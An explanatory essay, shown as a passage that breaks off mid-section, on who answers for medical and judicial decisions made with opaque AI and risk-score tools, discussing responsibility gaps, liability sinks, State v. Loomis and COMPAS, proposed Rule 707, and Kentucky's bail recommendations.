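# Who answers for clinical and judicial decisions made with opaque AI models

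## What it means to answer for a decision that a model helped to make

Doctors and judges increasingly make decisions with advice from artificial intelligence (AI) models. In a hospital, a model may estimate from a scan whether a tumour is malignant. In a court, a model may supply a risk score, a number or grade estimating how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a hearing. Some of these models are opaque, meaning that the professional using one cannot tell why it gave a particular output, because its workings are secret, too complex to follow, or both. When a decision turns out badly, patients, defendants, regulators and higher courts still expect the doctor or judge to answer for it.

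A hypothetical case in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) shows the difficulty of answering for such a decision. A radiologist studies a patient's X-ray and suspects cancer. A diagnostic model with a better record than his classifies the tumour as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the model before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, the diagnosis comes too late and the patient dies. Without the model, the radiologist would have trusted his own judgement. Neither he nor the programmers can say what in the image led to the output.

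The model in this story makes a prediction. A recommendation goes further and advises an action, such as skipping the biopsy, and a professional who departs from a recommendation overrides it. Overriding would not always have protected the radiologist from blame. If the model had been right and he had been wrong, the same family could have asked why he ignored it.

Tools that could put a doctor in this position are in everyday use. According to Medical Economics (2026), a trade magazine, hospitals use AI to flag abnormal findings on scans, predict which patients will deteriorate and help with triage, and also to handle documentation, billing and scheduling. Smaller practices are adopting transcription tools, decision support and chat programs for patients. A few products go further. Tanner (2026) reported in October, in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, that the company Doctronic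 is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah and has taken out malpractice insurance.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility here means being the person to whom a decision and its results are properly attributed. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Liability is the legal obligation to compensate for harm. Writers on medical AI often fail to distinguish the three. In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) found "accountability" used to mean responsibility, liability and transparency, and in some technical work, measurable properties of software such as reliability.

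The radiologist is responsible if the missed cancer can properly be called his mistake. He is accountable to his hospital and to the body that licenses him. In Britain the General Medical Council requires doctors to be able to justify their decisions, and a doctor who breaches its code can lose the right to practise. Programmers answer to no such body. The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society in their field, has a code of ethics, but its heaviest penalty is expulsion, and an expelled member can still write medical software. Whoever must pay compensation to the family is liable.

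These do not always apply together. A hospital may have to pay for an error that no member of its staff could have prevented. Even official advice sometimes mixes the terms. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025), a legal guide, reports that in April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards advised its members to hold clinicians liable when AI makes a medical error. But medical boards in the United States discipline doctors and do not award damages, so the advice concerns accountability as defined above.

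The most direct harm from an opaque model is to accountability. A radiologist who relied on one to judge a tumour benign can tell the patient's family that the model's record was better than his. That is a reason to trust the model in general, but it doesn't explain why this tumour looked benign, which is what the family wants to know.

### Secret, complex, or merely strange

Some opacity comes from secrecy, not from AI. A company may withhold a formula to protect its investment or to stop people from gaming the result. Selbst and Barocas (2018) point out in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that organisations kept the basis of their decisions secret long before machine learning. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity, at least for readers trained to understand what the company releases.

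Complexity is harder to fix. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are so numerous and interdependent that a person cannot follow them even when all of them are disclosed. Their test is whether someone can run the model in their head. Anyone could do this with an invented risk score that adds half a point for each year of age and one point for each unit of blood sugar. The relationship is linear (a year of age always adds the same amount), monotonic (the score never falls as age rises) and continuous (it has no sudden jumps), and it has only two variables, so it fits on a graph. If instead the effect of blood sugar depended on age, risk rose until sixty and then dipped, the score jumped at some threshold, and several hundred variables had similar complications, even a complete printout of the rules would not help a person follow the model.

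Neural networks, the models behind most image analysis, consist of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until examples produce the desired outputs. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), contrasted them with older expert systems, whose written rules an engineer could inspect and correct one at a time. A neural network has no such list of rules, so people can test it with new inputs but cannot simply look up what it has learned or, worse, failed to learn. In practice, a doctor at a bedside still can't do so.

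A professional may also be able to inspect a model and still find no reason in it that would justify a decision. Selbst and Barocas call such models nonintuitive. In an example they borrow from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, a marketer knows which shoes to advertise to people from the fruit they eat at breakfast. The correlation may be reliable and the rule short enough to memorise, but nobody can say why the correlation holds. A judge who could work out a score of this kind by hand would still have no reason to give in an opinion, even though the model is not opaque in the sense defined above. Medicine accepts unexplained results more readily. As the philosopher Alex London has argued, doctors routinely prescribe drugs whose causal mechanism is unclear, because trials show that the drugs work.

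The remedy therefore depends on whether the problem is a model's complexity or the strangeness of its rules. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, but its rules can still be strange. For strange rules, Selbst and Barocas recommend asking how the developers built the model and which alternatives they rejected and why, and requiring them to document these decisions.

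### What the law already requires

If the dead patient's family sued the radiologist, they would sue for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take the care the law requires. They would have to show that he fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent professional would have done in the same situation, and that a proper diagnosis would have made a difference. US courts have traditionally based the standard on what other doctors customarily do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body that publishes influential restatements of US law, approved a test of reasonable medical care under which a jury may find that customary practice itself falls short. The American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) adds that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

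If a court judges the radiologist by customary practice, his defence depends on whether other radiologists defer to such models. If the test is reasonable care, jurors could also consider the evidence that the model outperforms radiologists, and might one day fault a doctor for ignoring the model.

W. Nicholson Price and colleagues examined the legal risks of following or rejecting a model's advice in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2019. According to a summary by HealthExec, a trade site, doctors face a heightened legal risk if a patient is harmed after they follow a model's advice to give non-standard treatment or reject its advice to give standard care. The safest course is then to stay with standard treatment whatever the model recommends. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the same lawyers' concern that doctors may therefore reject advice that is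 better than their own judgement. That would be defensive practice, in which professionals choose the action that lowers their own risk of blame when another would serve the patient or the law better. This argument is deduced from legal doctrine, and the courts have done little to confirm or refute it. *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, finds little case law on who owed what care, what caused the harm, or how to divide the damages.

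The family could instead sue the model's maker. Under product liability, a maker has to pay for harm caused by a defective product, in principle without proof of carelessness. But the claimant has to identify and prove the defect, which takes expensive experts when the model is opaque. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, describe further obstacles in England and Wales, where the statute dates from 1987. Software delivered without hardware appears not to count as a product. Courts judge whether a product was defective when it was supplied, so later updates and learning do not count. Makers can also argue that the technical knowledge of the time did not allow them to find the defect.

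A negligence claim against the doctor faces none of these obstacles. If the court finds the doctor at fault, a hospital that employs the doctor is also liable under vicarious liability, the rule that an employer pays for an employee's wrongs. In most US states, too, the provider remains the liable party when an AI tool plays a part, according to Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI, quoted by Tanner.

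Judges must give reasons for many of their decisions, and a party who loses can challenge those reasons in a higher court, which may reverse the ruling. Misconduct can lead to discipline and, for a US federal judge, to impeachment. But an injured party generally cannot get damages from a judge, because judicial immunity broadly protects judicial acts. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court applied that immunity to an Indiana judge who had approved, without a hearing, a mother's petition to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter. A judge who relies on an opaque risk score therefore owes an explanation but no compensation. That explanation is incomplete, because an appeals court can see that the score was high but cannot examine why.

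### Nobody to blame

Philosophers had begun to worry about learning machines well before hospitals bought them. Matthias started from the ordinary view that people deserve blame only for what they know about and control. He argued that a maker hands control to the user by supplying an operating manual. The user then answers for a fire started by a candle in normal use, while the maker answers if the candle explodes. This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do. One of his examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its programmers had made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, which was the best they could do. The system was meant for places without a pathologist, so none could check each result. When a healthy patient receives a frightening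 diagnosis, nobody had enough control to deserve blame, which Matthias called a responsibility gap.

His argument only partly fits today's hospitals, because a doctor usually stands between the model and the patient. Lang and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of control. Clinicians ordinarily have a duty to anticipate errors, explain a diagnosis, answer for harm afterwards and prevent a repetition. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and they argue that an opaque model may make all four impossible. After a New York hospital wrongly discharged a 12-year-old boy in 2012 and he died of sepsis, it could rewrite its discharge checklist. On their argument, a hospital whose model misread one tumour can make no comparable correction. Their claim about prevention is too strong, because the hospital can withdraw the model or require a second reader, and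 the maker can retrain and retest it, even if neither learns why it misread that image.

Others deny that any gap exists. One objection is that if a well-tested model has become the standard of care, deferring to it was not wrong, and the death is a tragedy for which no one is to blame. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci holds instead that whoever delegates a task remains responsible for it, so the radiologist is to blame. Lang and colleagues reply to the first objection that a professional standard does not settle what is morally permissible. They argue against Di Nucci that the radiologist was weighing his own judgement against the model's better record, not offloading a chore, and that it would be odd for him to carry all the blame merely because the model can carry none.

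One proposed remedy is for the parties to take on the leftover responsibility voluntarily. Clinicians and hospitals would explain what happened and make amends, while developers would anticipate and correct errors. Critics worry that a doctor who accepts fault invites a lawsuit. Its proponents reply that better tools should mean fewer errors overall, but that does little to help a doctor who is sued after apologising.

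If responsibility gaps are common, inquiries into harm should tend to clear everyone involved and leave victims with nobody to hold to account.

### Blame for the nearest human

The opposite worry is that institutions will always find somebody to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a human operator with limited control can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology's reputation. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, headlines blamed human error. The operators had shut off the emergency pumps, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, and managers had ignored a filter problem for weeks. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested within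 days that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was off. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Elish does not expect blame to fall on the professional every time, which makes her idea easier to test. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction, and by the time the story reached the press, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer's software. If she is right, blame should fall on a doctor or judge when the error becomes public quickly, the model worked as designed, and the professional had a visible chance to step in. It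 should fall on the maker when the software clearly failed and investigators had time to establish that. Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents chosen to illustrate the idea, so it cannot show how often the pattern occurs.

Lawton and colleagues make an argument about legal liability that parallels Elish's argument about public blame. They use the term "liability sink", modelled on the heat sink that draws unwanted heat out of a machine, for a person who absorbs legal blame for a system's failures without having real control over it. The lead author, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declares himself "a potential liability sink" in the paper. In their example, a model uses a diabetic patient's electronic records to recommend starting insulin. The clinician talks to the patient, learns things the records leave out, and can accept or override the recommendation. She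 may not know that the model is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and its output may make her doubt her own assessment. Guidance from the National Health Service in England nonetheless leaves the final decision, and possibly the legal consequences, with her.

Claimants then sue the clinician and her employer because that is easiest. She could seek a contribution from the software company, but she would have to prove that the company was liable, and its contract may exclude such claims. The hospital will often pay in the end, so she mainly bears the finding of fault and the strain that goes with it. Lawton and colleagues would change the model's design as well as the law. The model could show the likely blood results or heart-attack risk under each treatment without recommending one, which would leave the clinician liable for a choice she understood.

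They argue from the structure of the law and cite no decided case in which a clinician lost this way. If they are right, we would expect patients to sue clinicians and hospitals far more readily than software companies, companies to seldom share the cost, and clinicians who see this coming to switch the models off.

Judges are immune from liability for their rulings, so a judge cannot be a liability sink in this sense, but can still be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame through reversal, discipline or press criticism. If an appeals court accepts a risk score when the vendor keeps secret how it is calculated, neither the judge nor the vendor is held responsible for an error in the score, and the defendant bears its effect on the sentence.

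## Eric Loomis and the secret risk score

The best-known American ruling on a secret risk score began with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin, in early 2013. Prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car and charged him as a repeat offender with recklessly endangering safety, fleeing a traffic officer, driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, and two firearms offences. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to fleeing the officer and driving without the owner's consent, which together carried a maximum sentence of seventeen and a half years. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

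Before the sentencing hearing, the state's Department of Corrections prepared a presentence report, the background file on an offender that a judge reads before passing sentence. The report included an assessment from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool made by Northpointe, now called Equivant. COMPAS uses an offender's criminal file and an interview to produce three risk scores from one to ten, for misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The department also stated in the report that risk scores were not meant to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. But the prosecutor urged the judge, Scott Horne, to use them in choosing the sentence.

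Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and record under supervision, and the risk tools, which suggested that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Horne also found the state's account of the shooting more believable than Loomis's and counted it against him. He sentenced Loomis to two years in prison and two of supervision for fleeing, and to four years in prison and three of supervision for driving the car. The sentences were consecutive, for a total of six years in prison and five of supervision.

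Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. A defence expert, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about prison, and that Judge Horne did not know whether it had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne denied the request, saying he had used the scores to corroborate his other findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them. In July 2016 all seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote the main opinion in *State v. Loomis*.

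### Three arguments about due process

Loomis argued that using the scores had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He did not argue that the judge lacked other grounds for the sentence, and his lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS.

Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose how COMPAS weighed its factors. Loomis's first argument was that he therefore could not check his scores. A defendant has a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and in *Gardner v. Florida* (1977) the US Supreme Court had set aside a death sentence because the judge had relied partly on a report that the defence had no chance to answer.

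Bradley answered that Loomis had seen everything the judge had seen. Loomis's report listed 21 questions with the answers entered for him, including twelve earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could correct a wrong answer or argue that other facts about him made the scores misleading. This deals with errors in the inputs but not in the formula. Suppose COMPAS gave unemployment the same weight as three earlier arrests. A defendant could confirm that he was unemployed but could not challenge the weighting, because neither he nor the judge would know about it.

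Evidence that the formula worked would have been the best substitute for seeing it, but the evidence before the court was mixed. A 2012 New York State study found the general reoffending scale satisfactory. A 2007 report for California's prison system could not recommend COMPAS for use on individuals, although a later Californian study found that the general scale met the conventional standard and the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not finished testing the tool on its own population. The court said it could not judge the reliability of this research and responded to the doubts by requiring warnings.

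Loomis's second argument was that COMPAS predicts the behaviour of groups, while a defendant has a right to an individual sentence. The department conceded much of this in its own guidance. It explained that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision would score medium or high for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence. It expected its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about one case in ten. Bradley agreed that a sentence determined by the score could violate due process. But she thought a judge who weighed the score alongside other facts would have more information about the defendant, and could disregard it where it did not fit.

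The third argument concerned gender. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used it because the method was secret. Loomis thought being male might count directly towards a higher score, while the state said the tool only compared men with men and women with women. Bradley held that this disagreement did not matter. Men reoffend more often than women on average, so a tool that ignored gender would misjudge both, and using it for accuracy was not discriminatory. She added that Loomis had not brought a claim under the separate constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and had not proved by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had relied on gender. A defendant who cannot find out how a score uses gender will struggle to prove that a judge relied on gender through the score.

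### Limits and warnings

The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone could be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to attach to probation. It barred them from using the scores to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, or as the determining factor on whether supervision in the community would be safe. A judge who consults a score must also explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. And every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must list these limits, together with five warnings:

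- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can pick out high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a check against Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment.
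- The tool was meant for the Department of Corrections, for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The permitted and forbidden uses overlap. For a defendant like Loomis, the alternative to community supervision is prison, so a judge who uses a score to help decide whether supervision would be safe is also using it to help decide whether to imprison him. The limits only make sense if "determine" means something like "settle on its own".

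### Considering a score and relying on it

In her concurrence, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack distinguished considering COMPAS from relying on it. The lower court had asked whether judges could rely on it, and the main opinion answered that they could consider it, but elsewhere used the two words interchangeably. Using a dictionary, she defined relying on something as depending on it, and considering something as observing or weighing it. Judges may consider COMPAS, she wrote, but basing a sentence on it would violate due process.

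But weighing a score implies that it can tip the balance. If a judge is undecided between probation and prison and a high score settles the matter, the sentence depended on the score, however many other factors she weighed. If the score may never decide a close case, there is little reason to show it to her. Roggensack's distinction can still hold as one of degree, where a score may be one reason among several but not the main one. An appeals court would then have to measure how much the score contributed.

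An appeals court has little evidence of how much a risk score influenced a sentence. The transcript shows which reasons the judge gave, but how much a judge says about a score may not reflect how much weight it carried. Horne had named the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation, yet the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he gave them little or no weight.

The court could also ask whether the other factors were enough to justify the sentence. They were, as Loomis's lawyer conceded. But the law left Judge Horne a wide range of sentences, and the factors that supported six years in prison might equally have supported four or eight. So even though the sentence was permissible without the score, Horne might not have chosen it if he hadn't seen the score.

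The only remaining evidence is Judge Horne's own word that the scores made no difference, which the court accepted. He may well have been right, but he said so only after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and people are poor judges of whether a number has shifted their own estimate. Better evidence would have to predate the challenge. For instance, a judge could write down a provisional sentence before opening the COMPAS report and then record any change, but the ruling does not require this.

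### Two criticisms of the warnings

Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the main opinion but argued in a concurrence that a judge who considers a risk tool should explain its strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant on the record at sentencing. Appeals courts could then review the judge's reasoning about the tool.

She also thought that the supreme court had not understood COMPAS. At the hearing the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court had refused without explanation. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. The brief might have helped with accuracy, but Northpointe was still claiming its formula as a trade secret, so the justices would probably not have learned how the scores were calculated. Her proposal has the same weakness, because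 a trial judge can hardly explain the strengths of a tool that seven justices could not get the lawyers on either side to describe.

The *Harvard Law Review*'s case comment *State v. Loomis* (2017) doubted that the warnings would change what judges do, because they call for scepticism without indicating how much. The warning about minority offenders, for example, mentions that studies have raised questions but doesn't name the studies or give their results. The news organisation ProPublica had analysed the scores of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. A judge who reads only the warning would not learn the size of the gap or that it is disputed.

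The comment also described pressures on judges to rely on the scores. Some states require judges to look at risk assessments, and professional bodies recommend them. Even a judge who has read every warning may be affected by anchoring, in which people's estimates tend to move towards a number they have seen, even when they know it is weak evidence. The *Review* therefore suggested excluding tools whose makers keep the method secret, or limiting their use until researchers had tested them further.

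### What is probably inside COMPAS

Courts would lose less by excluding secret tools if the secret formulas are simple, and the one in COMPAS probably is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk assessment in criminal courts. They report that Equivant publishes little about how COMPAS works, but that researchers who have tried to reconstruct it found something close to a linear sum, in which each fact about the defendant adds a fixed number of points. If the reconstructions are right, a judge who had the weights could work out a score by hand.

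Most other court tools are simple too. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool for decisions before trial, has nine factors with whole-number weights that seem to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The Level of Service Inventory, common in sentencing and probation, has its origins in 1990s clinical psychology. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. One likely reason is that complex models gain most from rich data such as images or speech, whereas these tools use a short list of facts such as age and criminal record.

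COMPAS is opaque mainly because its developer keeps its workings secret for commercial reasons, not because it is complex. A court or legislature could remove most of that opacity by requiring disclosure as a condition of use, though the rules might still look strange to people who read them.

The tools' accuracy is moderate. Researchers usually report it as the area under the curve, or AUC. One way to understand the figure is to pick at random one person who reoffended and one who did not. The AUC is the probability that the tool gave the reoffender the higher score, with ties counted as half. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take their ranges from two earlier reviews:

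| Tools reviewed | Year of review | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six pretrial tools, including COMPAS | 2021 | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Nine sentencing tools, all studies | 2022 | 0.42 to 0.82 |
| Nine sentencing tools, studies of more than 500 people | 2022 | 0.57 to 0.75 |

At an AUC of 0.70, if you compare a person who reoffends with one who doesn't, the tool gives the wrong person the higher score about three times in ten. That is much better than chance, but much less accurate than most people would expect from a score presented as a scientific measurement. The AUC also doesn't show how many people with a given score go on to reoffend, which a judge would want to know and few studies report. Studies usually count a new arrest or conviction as reoffending, so a tool may partly be predicting where the police look.

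The dispute over race depends partly on arithmetic that the warnings leave out. Suppose a tool is equally reliable for two groups of 100 people, so that in each group 60% of those it marks high risk and 20% of those it marks low risk reoffend. It marks 50 people high risk in the first group and 20 in the second. In the first group, 60 people do not reoffend, and the tool wrongly marked 20 of them (33%) high risk. In the second, 72 people do not reoffend, and it wrongly marked 8 of them (11%) high risk. A high-risk mark is equally reliable in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are three times as likely to receive one in the first group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that when groups reoffend at different rates, no model can satisfy both standards of fairness, equal reliability and equal error rates, except in highly unusual circumstances. Somebody has to choose between them, and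 when the formula is secret, the vendor may do so without the court knowing there was a choice.

### The case for the ruling

The Wisconsin court's alternative to COMPAS was also opaque. Judges estimated the risk of reoffending long before they had software, and a judge's hunch has no published weights or error rate either. A defendant who receives a COMPAS report can at least see the score and the answers entered for him, and his lawyer can challenge both, but they can't inspect the judge's intuition. Bradley quoted an earlier Wisconsin decision warning judges against conclusions about human nature that merely seem right at the moment.

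Evidence published since 2016 also weakens the worry about anchoring. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges often override the tools' recommendations, as judges in Virginia did with a sentencing tool, and that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They found no sign that judges rely on the tools too heavily. This supports the court's argument that judges can consider a score without deferring to it. But the evidence is about averages, mostly from other tools, and an appeals court cannot use it to determine what happened in one sentencing.

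The ruling also leaves judges accountable for most of what they decide. Horne had to give reasons apart from the score, and a higher court could examine each of them. If those reasons would have produced the same sentence, Loomis lost nothing. This defence of the ruling is weakest in close cases, where a score adds a year or makes the difference between probation and prison. The defendant then serves time because of a calculation that nobody in the courtroom can explain, and neither the warnings nor the independent reasons would reveal this. Requiring vendors to disclose their formulas would have met this objection while still letting judges use the scores. Because COMPAS seems to be a simple tool, the court would probably have lost nothing except Northpointe's cooperation.

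### Later courts and proposed Rule 707

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017, which left the ruling in force without endorsing it. That year the Kansas Court of Appeals held in *State v. Walls* that a trial court had violated due process by refusing a man access to his full risk assessment when setting the terms of his probation. The two rulings are consistent, because Loomis had received his answers and scores and lacked only the formula. Iowa's supreme court considered challenges to a different tool in 2018 and 2019 but did not decide the due-process question, because the defendants had not raised it at sentencing. No court in these cases made a vendor reveal how its tool calculated risk.

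Federal rule-makers have meanwhile tried to address opaque models through the rules of evidence. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a party who calls an expert witness must show that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and reliably applies reliable methods. A party might avoid that test by offering a model's output without an expert. The first draft of a new Rule 707, reproduced in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, went out for public comment in August 2025. It would have applied the same test to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except for the output of simple scientific instruments.

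Judge Jesse Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) describes mixed comments on the draft. Some commenters saw no problem yet to solve, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that prosecutors and other parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most found the term "machine-generated" too broad. In May 2026 the committee, which Furman chairs, narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence, added a duty to notify the other side, and made expert testimony the normal requirement. But it did not recommend adopting the new version or publishing it for comment.

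According to the explanatory note to the revised draft, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should in most cases find that the party offering the result has not proved it reliable. The party may still succeed by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and by producing studies that show a low error rate. The note also directs judges to ask whether the other side has received enough information about how and why the process works, and whether independent evaluators have access to it. A secret COMPAS score with no local validation would have had trouble meeting those standards in 2016.

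The rule may never take effect. The committee kept a revised draft for further study. The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin writes that the proposal did not survive public comment (abstract in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*), but that is true only of the first draft. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules.

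Even if adopted, Rule 707 would not help a defendant in Loomis's position. It would bind only federal courts, and the revised draft covers evidence presented at trial. Loomis had argued that COMPAS would fail the reliability test for expert evidence, but Bradley replied in a footnote that the court need not consider this because Wisconsin's rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. The federal rules of evidence, apart from those on privilege, do not apply at sentencing or bail hearings either. A judge could therefore exclude a secret risk score from a trial as unreliable and, after a conviction, read the same score before sentencing the defendant.

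## Kentucky bail judges and the algorithm's recommendations

The Wisconsin Supreme Court had no way to measure how much a risk score had influenced one judge in one case, but researchers can better measure such effects across thousands of cases. A 2011 change to Kentucky's bail law let them test whether judges decide differently when a tool that already predicts risk also recommends what to do about it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that they do. She argues that the recommendations changed decisions by taking some of the blame off the judge.

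### Mistakes that show and mistakes that don't

After an arrest, a US judge usually decides within minutes on what terms the defendant may leave jail before trial. One option is money bail, a sum that the defendant must post to get out. In August 2018 a judge in Fayette County, Kentucky, set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, who faced drug, traffic and gun charges. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial, according to McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*

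If the judge had released White and White had hurt someone, people would have known whose decision it was. Because White stayed in jail, nobody can say whether he would have kept out of trouble and turned up for court. Detention removes the evidence that could show it was unnecessary, so judges will probably never find out that they detained the wrong person, though they may read in the newspaper about someone they should not have released.

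Researchers can measure needless detention across a group. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (2025), Albright studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences. The programme cut the total hours they spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Much of that jail time had evidently prevented very little crime. But a result like this doesn't show which people a judge detained needlessly, so it is hard to hold a particular judge to account.

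Judges expect more public criticism for releasing someone who then hurts somebody than for detaining someone who posed little risk. Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*. One said the worst nightmare of the job was letting someone out on a lower bond who then hurts somebody. Judges in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid making a decision today that would put them in the paper tomorrow. Esthappan found no similar public process for holding judges to account when they detained low-risk defendants.

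Elections make the problem worse. Kentucky was one of 29 states that elected their trial judges when Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reviewed risk assessment in Kentucky and Virginia for the American Constitution Society, a legal advocacy group. They describe a common belief that voters will turn against a judge if a released defendant commits a crime, but may never hear about the harmless people the judge detains.

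### Two theories of what advice does

Kentucky judges mostly set bail by telephone. A court officer interviews the defendant, calculates a risk score and calls the judge, usually within a day of the arrest. From March 2011 to June 2013, officers used the same checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions, a simple tool like most in American courts. Being charged while another case was pending added seven points, the most for any answer, and having no verified local address added two. The total ranged from 0 to 24, but the officer told the judge only whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and above).

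Kentucky's House Bill 463, which took effect on June 8, 2011, recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge who disagreed could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

The advice was far more lenient than the judges had been. About 90% of defendants fell into the low and moderate groups, but before the law, judges had waived money bail for only 32% of defendants. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to set the cutoff below a score of 4 instead of 14. The scores were compatible with either cutoff, and legislators chose the higher one because they wanted fewer people in jail.

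Albright set out two theories of how such advice might work. On the first, a recommendation matters only because it gives judges information about risk. Kentucky's judges could already hear the risk level, and the advice followed mechanically from it, so on this theory their decisions should not have changed. On the second theory, advice changes the consequences of a mistake for the judge. If a defendant commits a crime after the state recommended release, the judge can point to that recommendation. This theory implies that judges would become more lenient with low- and moderate-risk defendants and treat high-risk defendants as before.

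An example with invented numbers shows how the second theory works. Suppose a judge gives the blame for a release that goes wrong a weight of 10 and the downside of detaining someone a weight of 2, and that money bail always leads to detention. The expected blame for a release is the risk multiplied by 10, so the judge releases anyone whose risk is below 20%. If a recommendation to release cuts the blame to 7, the threshold rises to 2 divided by 7, or about 29%. The judge now releases a defendant with a 25% risk, despite thinking him as dangerous as before.

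Albright's own model also allows for defendants who pay their bail and leave. If half of them do, setting bail has an expected cost of 1 in the example, and the threshold moves from 10% to about 14%. She assumes that the judge takes no blame if one of these defendants reoffends, because the decision to demand money looks sensible in hindsight. Judges are immune from damages, so her term "liability" refers to harm to their reputation, which can lose them an election.

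### What happened after June 2011

Albright analysed records of more than 130,000 cases in two ways. The first, differences-in-differences, compares how much two groups changed over the same period. Albright subtracted the change among high-risk defendants from the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants to remove any shift that affected both groups equally, such as judges becoming more lenient with everyone. By this measure, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, a relative increase of about 50%.

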